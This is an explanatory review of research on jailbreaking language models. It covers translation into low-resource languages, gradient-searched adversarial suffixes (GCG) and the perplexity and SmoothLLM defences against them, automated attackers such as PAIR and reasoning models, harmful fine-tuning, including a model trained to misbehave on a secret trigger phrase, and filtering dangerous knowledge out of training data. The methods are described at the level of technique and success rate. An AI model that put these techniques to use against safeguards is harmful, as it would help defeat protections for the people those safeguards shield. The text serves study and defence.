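Some leading models no longer have the gap, but three open-weight models have a larger one than GPT-4 had in 2023. Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a gap within one point, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro contradicts this. The rate can still be high when the gap is small. They report 22% for high-resource languages, far above the 3.6% that GPT-4 scored in 2023, although the models and the grading were different.

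Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also conclude in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* that plain translation has mostly stopped working. They sent 47 of the MultiJail prompts to seven models from 2024 and 2025 in four African languages. The success rate exceeded 10% only on DeepSeek-V3, where it was 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili. They contrast this with a rate of 83% for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023, but that figure comes from the test with the AIM persona. Without the persona, Swahili and Javanese averaged about 8%, so the comparison does not show a fall. The Zulu result is better evidence, since GPT-4 answered 53% of Zulu requests in 2023, although those requests came from a different set.

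*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by national AI institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They sent up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and people checked the replies. On average, 85% of one model's replies and 74% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. On privacy, English did worse than some other languages.

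Jailbreak resistance was the weakest category in the joint test. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time. However, the prompts in this category came from a prompt-injection benchmark, so they mostly tested whether a prompt could make a model ignore earlier instructions. The AI judge was also unreliable, and disagreed with people on 19% of the Japanese replies. The models are old for a 2026 paper because the exercise began much earlier. The Australian government's page about it, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), first appeared in February 2025.

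Newer tests confirm that the safety gap between English and other languages now depends heavily on the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across a four-language sample that included English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across the sample. English prompts make up a quarter of the sample, so Gemini's score in the other three languages was about 0.49. Among the open-weight models in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translation made attacks 2.4 to 4.4 times as successful on Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models. Attack success rates stayed near or below 1% on Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, but the smaller GPT-OSS model also refused 32 to 45% of harmless requests.

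Some models are now less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford, collected 1.9 million responses to MultiJail from 61 configurations of commercial models, and 22 of the configurations did worse in English. The 22 configurations cover fewer models than that, because the same model counts several times at different randomness settings. Sixteen were Grok, four were DeepSeek and two were Claude. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of prompts in English and 12% in Bengali. Only about 2% of the Grok replies they checked showed that it had failed to understand the prompt. GPT models, by contrast, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

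To find out which requests fail in which languages, Zhang and colleagues used a formula from educational testing:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general robustness and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of refusing has three parts: β for the request in English, γ for the language as a whole, and τ for the particular combination of request and language. α sets how sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. If α is 1 and robustness exceeds difficulty by 2, the model gives a safe reply 88% of the time. Raising τ by 1 lowers this to 73%.

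The formula detects weaknesses that an average can hide. About 44% of the prompts compared were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, against 17–27% in the other seven languages. The worst cases more often involved physical crimes such as theft than abstract subjects such as discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal in Korean. Their main test used 1,235 harmful tasks, most of them embedded in jailbreaks that experts had refined on American models. Translating the tasks into Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points out of 100, partly because the jailbreaks depended on their English wording. When Lee and colleagues made the requests without jailbreaks, five commercial models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points, but five open-weight models complied more,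 by 6 points. Models also refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean, so some of the extra caution was indiscriminate.

Researchers have trouble measuring the gap in languages with even less training data. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. But *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often responded to harmful prompts in African languages with off-topic text, and that AI judges had trouble grading the replies. So a low refusal rate in these languages could mean that the model is easy to jailbreak or that it barely understands the question.

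### How the prediction fared

The theory of mismatched generalization matched the 2023 results well. Wei and colleagues named translation as a possible attack before the two October studies measured it, and their theory predicted the right order of language tiers. It also explained why a model can be safer in a language it barely understands. But it was only partly successful as a forecast, because people were already trying other languages and codes, and it included no date or success rate for any of them.

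The claim that scale alone would not close the gap has some support. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, has a gap of nearly nine points, while Gemma 2 9B, with 9 billion, has almost none. But the gap has also disappeared from leading commercial models, even though the Frontier Model Forum writes that safety training rarely covers languages other than English, and then only a few widely used ones. The leading companies may train in more languages than the Forum's description suggests. Or refusals learned in English may carry over better in more capable models, in which case Wei and colleagues were too pessimistic about scale. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies don't publish their safety training data.

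Mismatched generalization does not predict that some models would be safer outside English. It explains why an unfamiliar input might slip past a model's safety training, but not why one might make the model more cautious. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for this either.

The gap persists in several open-weight models and probably in many languages that nobody tests. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests of whether a model will help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with serious cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English, so the size of the gap for these requests is largely unknown.

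## From July 2023: attacks found by machines

People thought up nearly all the jailbreaks of early 2023, even when they used a translation service or a cipher to apply them. That July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an algorithm could find them instead. The algorithm produced strings of characters and word fragments that meant nothing to a reader. Adding one to the end of a forbidden request often made the model answer, and the strings also worked on commercial models that the algorithm had no access to.

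### How the search works

The first few words of a reply largely settle whether it will be a refusal. Wei and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 answered more harmful requests when told to begin enthusiastically. Zou and colleagues turned this weakness into a number that a computer could minimise:

loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request + string)

The loss is low when the model is likely to begin by agreeing. On an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if one token in the string were swapped for another. The algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), tests a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. To get a universal jailbreak, Zou and colleagues searched for one string that lowered the total loss over 25 harmful requests.

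A string found by GCG worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna 7B and 84% of those to Llama 2 7B. The best earlier method, AutoPrompt, did as well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2. The two algorithms are almost the same, except that AutoPrompt picks one position in the string before it looks for a swap, while GCG considers every position.

Zou and colleagues then took strings they had found on several open models at once and tried them on five commercial models.

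| Model | Request alone | Best short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The result surprised people partly because automatic search had a poor record on text. An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts until a classifier fails, but text changes only by whole tokens, and some researchers had reported that they couldn't get reliable attacks this way. It was even more surprising that the attacks transferred between models. Keeping a model's parameters secret prevents outsiders from running the search on it, but that doesn't help much if they can run the search on a model with public parameters and reuse the result.

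Nobody has fully explained the transfer. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled them. That doesn't explain why the strings also worked on PaLM 2, although PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. After a certain point, longer searches produced strings that transferred less well, which suggests that the strings had become fitted to quirks of the open models.

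### Filters and votes

The strings had an obvious flaw, which was that they looked like gibberish. In late August 2023, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, proposed detecting them by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

log perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(token *i* | earlier tokens)

The perplexity is 20 if the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if it gives each token a probability of 1 in 5,000, as it might with random fragments. A filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

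Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested such a filter on five small open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (September 2023). They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among Zou's harmful requests without the strings, so that ordinary language would pass. The filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with the strings added. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% when it checked the text in windows of ten tokens. Jain and colleagues thought dropping one in ten honest requests would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks.

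Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added perplexity to the loss, but the search struggled to find strings that were both effective and easy to predict. At the strongest setting at which the attack was still of any use, nearly all the strings passed the simple filter but only 20% passed the windowed one. They found this encouraging, because attackers had broken nearly every comparable detector for images. Zou and colleagues had been more pessimistic. The best defences for image models were slow, made the models worse and stopped only a narrow class of attacks, and they suspected that defences for language models would have the same problems.

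*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 5 October 2023) exploited a different flaw, the fragility of the strings. Changing 10% of their characters could cut their success rate to below 1%. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and sends them all to the model. If most of the replies are harmful, it returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a safe one.

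The vote makes the defence much more reliable than a single altered copy. If α is the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the chance that SmoothLLM blocks the attack with *N* copies is

P(blocked) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

If one copy blocks the attack 80% of the time, ten copies block it 99.4% of the time. In the experiments, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. An adaptive version of GCG did no better.

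Running ten copies takes about ten times as much computation as running one, although Robey and colleagues note that the attacker needs about 256,000 queries to find a string. The altered characters also make legitimate questions harder to read. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this problem by answering the original prompt whenever the vote came out safe.

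### Why attacks became readable

Both defences depended on the strings being unnatural. A harmful request wrapped in a plausible story has low perplexity, and a few typing errors barely change its meaning. Robey and colleagues later tested SmoothLLM on fluent attacks written by another model. It only halved the attacks' success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it did far better on GPT-3.5. Across four models, it cut the rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

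So attackers had good reason to switch to readable text. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes unreadable prompts as easy to block and presents model-written prompts as the response. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls low perplexity a de facto constraint on new attacks. Attackers also had reason to abandon string searches because they needed an enormous number of queries and access to some model's parameters.

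The perplexity filter still works on the attacks it was built for. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports automated prompt-injection attacks on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The filter worked extremely well against a method that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. It takes little extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but code, web addresses and mathematics can trigger false alarms.

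Some search algorithms now produce fluent strings, which can keep a prompt's overall perplexity normal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) describe a detector that instead looks for a lasting change partway through the prompt in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. It measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, compares this with the model's uncertainty on the fixed system prompt, and keeps a running total of the excess. An isolated odd word raises the total briefly before it falls back to zero, while an added string keeps raising it. The detector may not help when another model wrote the entire prompt, because the text may not change partway through.

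### One model attacks another

A week after SmoothLLM, several of the same researchers published an attack that avoided gibberish. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). One language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the exchange to revise its prompt. It uses the same kinds of tricks as the handwritten jailbreaks, such as role-play and appeals to authority, and needs no access to the target's parameters.

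Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests, with at most 90 queries for each. They used Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the attacker. For comparison, they tried ten of the most successful prompts from Jailbreak Chat.

| Target | PAIR's success rate | Queries per success | Average handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
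| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |

GCG used about 256,000 queries per request, thousands of times as many as PAIR, and succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 2% of those to Llama 2. A successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost less than three cents.

But the query counts leave out failed attacks. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48 requests after an average of 23.7 queries and used all 90 allowed queries on each of the other 52. Including the failed requests, it used about 121 queries per success. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives more than 2,200. The success rates may be too low, because the judge had missed 47% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels. Chao and colleagues chose this judge because it rarely raised false alarms.

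GCG's 2% on Llama 2 is also far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported for the same model, using different requests and a different judge. In a third test, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* allowed 15 tries per request and got 42%.

The strings seem to have stopped transferring well to newer models. Strings found on Vicuna worked on 4% of Chao's requests to a January 2024 version of GPT-4, whereas Zou's best short string had a success rate of 34.5% on the March 2023 version. In the *CASCADE* test, GCG's success rate was 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 7% and 5% for plain requests given the same number of tries. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had seen Zou's preliminary results before publication, so they had time to prepare. But we can't tell from these figures whether the companies trained against the strings or later models resisted them for other reasons.

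### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR gave the attacking model detailed instructions and showed the target one prompt at a time. By 2025, a model could run a whole conversation with much less help. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, February 2026) used reasoning models as attackers. These models write out a plan, which the target can't see, before each reply.

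In the study's 2025 preprint, four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, each attacked nine targets. The attacker received one set of instructions and a harmful goal, then had ten turns of conversation without human help. The 70 goals ranged from cybercrime to poisons. Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every reply from 0 to 5 for harm, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also both an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target.

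The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply scored 5. Each goal had 360 replies, and one scored 5 was enough to count as a success. The rates for individual targets are lower, even though each counts a success by any of the four attackers.

| Target | Goals with a reply scored 5 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
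| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score against at least one target for 90% of the goals, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target and sometimes mistakenly began defending against the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after succeeding, while Grok 3 Mini kept prompting the target for more detail.

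When Hagendorff and colleagues put the goals directly to the targets, the worst result was a top score on 4% of the goals. This shows that the conversations worked, but not that the attackers' reasoning was the cause, because the direct test also lacked the ten-turn conversation and no attacker was a model without reasoning. The judges also agreed only moderately on exact scores.

The attackers invented few tactics of their own. They used flattery or friendly rapport in 85% of their messages, an educational or research pretext in 69% and a hypothetical scenario in 66%. Most of these tactics were already in their instructions, and the pretexts resemble the cover stories in the Talos logs. In this experiment, automation made old tricks easier to use but didn't reveal a new weakness to exploit.

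### The capability gap

If stronger models make better attackers, the capabilities of the attacker and the target might predict how well an attack will work. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models so that they wouldn't refuse to attack, then ran up to four methods, including PAIR, on 50 harmful requests. Each method had up to 25 tries per request, and the best method's result counted.

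They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of subjects from physics to law. The attackers' average success rate rose almost in a straight line with this score. For a single target, they plotted success against the gap between the two models' scores:

logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

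The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 89% to 99% counts as a bigger advance than going from 20% to 30%. The resulting curve is S-shaped, with success high while the attacker is stronger than the target and falling quickly once the target is stronger.

Panfilov and colleagues give *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79 for the typical target. Taken literally, these values imply a 31% success rate when attacker and target have equal scores, which doesn't fit their results for individual targets. The median *b* for those targets is 1.23, excluding the same four early Llama models that they excluded, and this gives a 77% success rate. The published value would make sense if −0.79 were the gap at which success reaches 50%, because the success rate at equal scores would then be 80%.

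The difference matters for their forecast about people. They assume that a human attacker scores 89.8% and ask what happens as models improve. Here is what the curve gives on each reading:

| Target's score | −0.79 as the 50% point | −0.79 as *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 80% | 31% |
| 95% | 51% | 11% |
| 98% | 17% | 2% |

Both columns fall, so the main prediction is that people working by hand will become worse at jailbreaking models more capable than they are. But the timing is very uncertain, and it depends on small differences near the top of a multiple-choice test, where a point or two may reflect faulty questions more than ability.

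Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve to the Qwen2.5 family and compared it with results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. They describe the match as close but give no error figure. Every attacker scored lower than these targets, so the comparison covered only the lower part of the curve. Even when they fitted curves directly to the closed models, the gap between attacker and target scores accounted for only 68% of the variation in success rates on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 31% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% on o3.

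Safety training can matter more than the gap. When attacker and target have equal scores, the fitted curves give a success rate of about 95% on Qwen2.5 32B and under 2% on Llama 2 7B. Panfilov and colleagues treat the early Llama models as outliers and note that the Llama 2 models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Hagendorff's results support this, since Llama 3.1 70B resisted attacks better than several newer models. A developer's model could therefore resist attacks much better or worse than the curve predicts.

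The curve also depends on general ability being a good guide to skill at attacking, which it may not be for models trained specifically to attack. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes "investigator" models with as few as one billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger ones. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but say that attackers trained on one target often do badly on newer ones.

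Human attackers may also keep succeeding for longer than the forecast suggests. A person who finds a trick can reuse it on other requests and share it, which no model in the experiment did. In the *CASCADE* test, templates that disguise a request as another kind of task succeeded more often than prompts written by an attacking model. The best template reached a success rate of 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4 within 36 tries, while the best model-written attacks reached 87% and 17% within 80. People can also use a strong model as an assistant, so their ability won't stay fixed.

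### Whether automation favours attack or defence

Developers can run the same attacks on their own models, pair the successful ones with refusals, and add the pairs to the training data. This is called adversarial training, and in 2023 it was hardly practical against optimised strings. Jain and colleagues estimated that finding one string took 100,000 to a million times more computation than an attack on an image classifier, and they could not get the methods used for images to work well on text. Model-written attacks removed much of that obstacle, because a developer can collect thousands of them with the computation needed to find a few strings.

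There is some evidence that the training works. Llama 3 8B appears to have had it, and Panfilov's curve gives a 14% attack success rate against it when the attacker and target have equal scores, compared with 39% for its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. But the training may protect a model mainly against attacks like those it was trained on, and Meta's later models went back to the general trend.

Attackers may have the advantage because they need only one success, while the developer has to stop every attempt. Attacks can also take little effort, and Hagendorff's attackers needed only a set of written instructions. Every new open-weight model helps attackers too. A chatbot that was safe against the best free attacker in January may be vulnerable in June without having changed, which is why Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes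 out. They also cite Howe and colleagues, who compared the effects of using more computation for attacks and for adversarial training, and concluded that attackers gain more.

A leading developer, however, has a better attacker than most outsiders do. Before release, it can attack its newest model with a copy that doesn't refuse requests. Attacker and target are then equally capable, and on the more plausible reading of Panfilov's curve, about 80% of the attacks should succeed. Outsiders with a weaker open-weight model should find fewer successful attacks. The developer can also work with the model's parameters and send as many harmful queries as it likes, while an outsider who sends dozens risks a ban.

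Defenders can also combine methods, so a single prompt has to get past all of them. *CASCADE* tested 15 defences and found that none was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations blocked far more attacks with little loss of quality on ordinary questions. However, it tested only single prompts, not the long conversations that Hagendorff's attackers used.

Automation probably favours the defender when a company has a stronger model than its attackers, tests with it and can update its service after release. Claude 4 Sonnet's result shows that a model can resist this kind of attacker, although the test was limited to four attackers with simple instructions. The advantage moves to the attacker when a model stays the same while free attackers improve. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because their developers can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

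## From October 2023: open-weight models and changes to the model itself

The personas, translations and computer searches of 2023 all left the model unchanged. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also change it by training it further on harmful requests paired with answers. This gets the same forbidden help as a jailbreak, often with less work, though it isn't strictly a jailbreak.

Having a copy gives an attacker other advantages. The attacker supplies all the text the model works from, so they can write the first words of its reply as well as the request. Wei and Zou had both shown how much those first words matter. The attacker can also run the model without safeguard classifiers. No provider sees the requests, and there is no account to suspend. If the developer later trains a more resistant version, copies already downloaded don't change.

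### How little retraining it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose parameters are secret. For a fee, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples that customers uploaded, then gave them access to the resulting model.

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to lower a loss of this form:

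loss = −Σ log P(example answer | example request)

Fine-tuning lowers a loss similar to GCG's, but it changes the model's parameters instead of the prompt, so its effect carries over to requests that were not among the training examples.

Qi and colleagues tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 areas that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. None of these requests appeared in the harmful training examples. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

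| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 on obedience, none harmful (best result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, an ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Five parameter updates undid much of Llama 2's safety training, which had used thousands of examples or more. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially, which is consistent with the results of Nikolić's later experiment with maths problems.

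Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make a model more helpful, and nobody designed them as an attack. Training on them may erase some of the model's safety training, or training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Either way, a company that adapts a model for its own customers could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

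### Screening the fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the examples before it trains on them. OpenAI was already doing this in 2023, but its screening let through all 100 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues separately tried OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 examples, which shows that much better screening was possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged the ten examples about obedience, because those examples contained nothing harmful.

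The company can also mix its own refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. The company can instead test the finished model before letting the customer use it. To see whether an attacker could evade such a test, Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of requests without the phrase and 63.3% of requests with it.

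They told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and predicted that providers would keep tightening their screening while attackers kept writing less obvious examples. Sixteen months later, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then allowed customers to fine-tune. Its paper *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all still vulnerable, despite added safety measures such as restrictions on training data. A provider can limit the damage by not offering its best models for fine-tuning. Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest model Anthropic let customers fine-tune, was the smallest of its generation.

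### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Early in 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Fortune (2025), all 50 worked. Leading open-weight models now refuse nearly every plainly stated harmful request, but two FAR.AI tests from 2026 suggest that this has done little to stop jailbreaks.

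In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorist activities. The model refused all the plain requests, but under three attacks that needed no expertise in machine learning, it complied with 98–100% in every area. The "jailbreak tax", the ability a model loses when jailbroken, was close to zero in biology, chemistry and coding. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest was a jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, that somebody had posted on social media, and it worked unchanged.

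Struppek and colleagues present this as a danger of open-weight releases, but they ran the attacks through DeepSeek's own online service. DeepSeek could have put a filter there, or trained the new model against the jailbreak prompt, which was already public. The open release does make the failure permanent in every downloaded copy. It was also easy to predict that the old jailbreak would still work, and a developer can check for this before release by trying every public jailbreak for its last model on the next one.

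In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under one simple, already known attack. For both models, the refusal rate on direct requests barely predicted how they behaved under attack.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

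If an attacker can always undo refusal, a developer can instead try to release a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

The researchers first had another model compile a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They flagged any training document containing at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, 8.4% of those in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to recheck the flagged documents and restore the ones that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

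To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, where chance would give 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version and showed no loss in unrelated subjects.

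The filtered models also withstood retraining much better than models with earlier defences, whose protection had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, and the models still substantially resisted learning it. Circuit breaking, one of the best earlier defences, trains a model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it deals with a dangerous subject. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopedia text. Fine-tuning on the same text did not reduce the filtered models' ignorance.

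The attack's ten thousand steps required little computing, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. The dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They admit that nobody knows how good such material would have to be.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. This argument works well for a single fact, but less well for a long project in which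 the model has to combine many papers and explain them to a beginner.

The method also seems to work better for some harms than others. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no special facts to insult someone or agree to a bad request. If they are right, hacking should be harder to filter out than biology, because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill.

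These were small models, well below the standard of others their size, and a larger one might work out more of what the filter removed. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), the first evidence on size, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, over a roughly 100-fold range of training computation. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. With filtering, their largest model needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn the same amount about medicine. The filtered models could still be trained to behave properly when medicine came up.

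### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Moonshot tried a version of this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. When it announced the model in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking-related data from both the training text and the exercises used for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), while keeping general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

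Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The model gets a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for two other models.

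| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so the removal cut the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Allowing three attempts makes the difference look smaller than it is. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would succeed on a single attempt about 54% of the time without the removal and 43% with it. That is still a modest reduction, and 81% with three attempts is a high score for a model anyone can download.

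Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and Maier points out that outsiders can't check its comparison with closed models. The difficulty of the tasks is also hard to judge. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choosing, which it had done on a third of Moonshot's tasks. The 81% might therefore be much lower on harder targets.

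A more serious gap is that Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released. It doesn't measure how quickly somebody could train the hacking skill back in, which is the test that made the *Deep Ignorance* results interesting. It might be quick. Maier writes that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so Moonshot apparently removed the data after the model had learned a good deal, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start.

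### Whether attackers move to open models

As closed models become harder to jailbreak, attackers have more reason to use open ones. Attackers who switch get a less capable model that follows their instructions, so the choice also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

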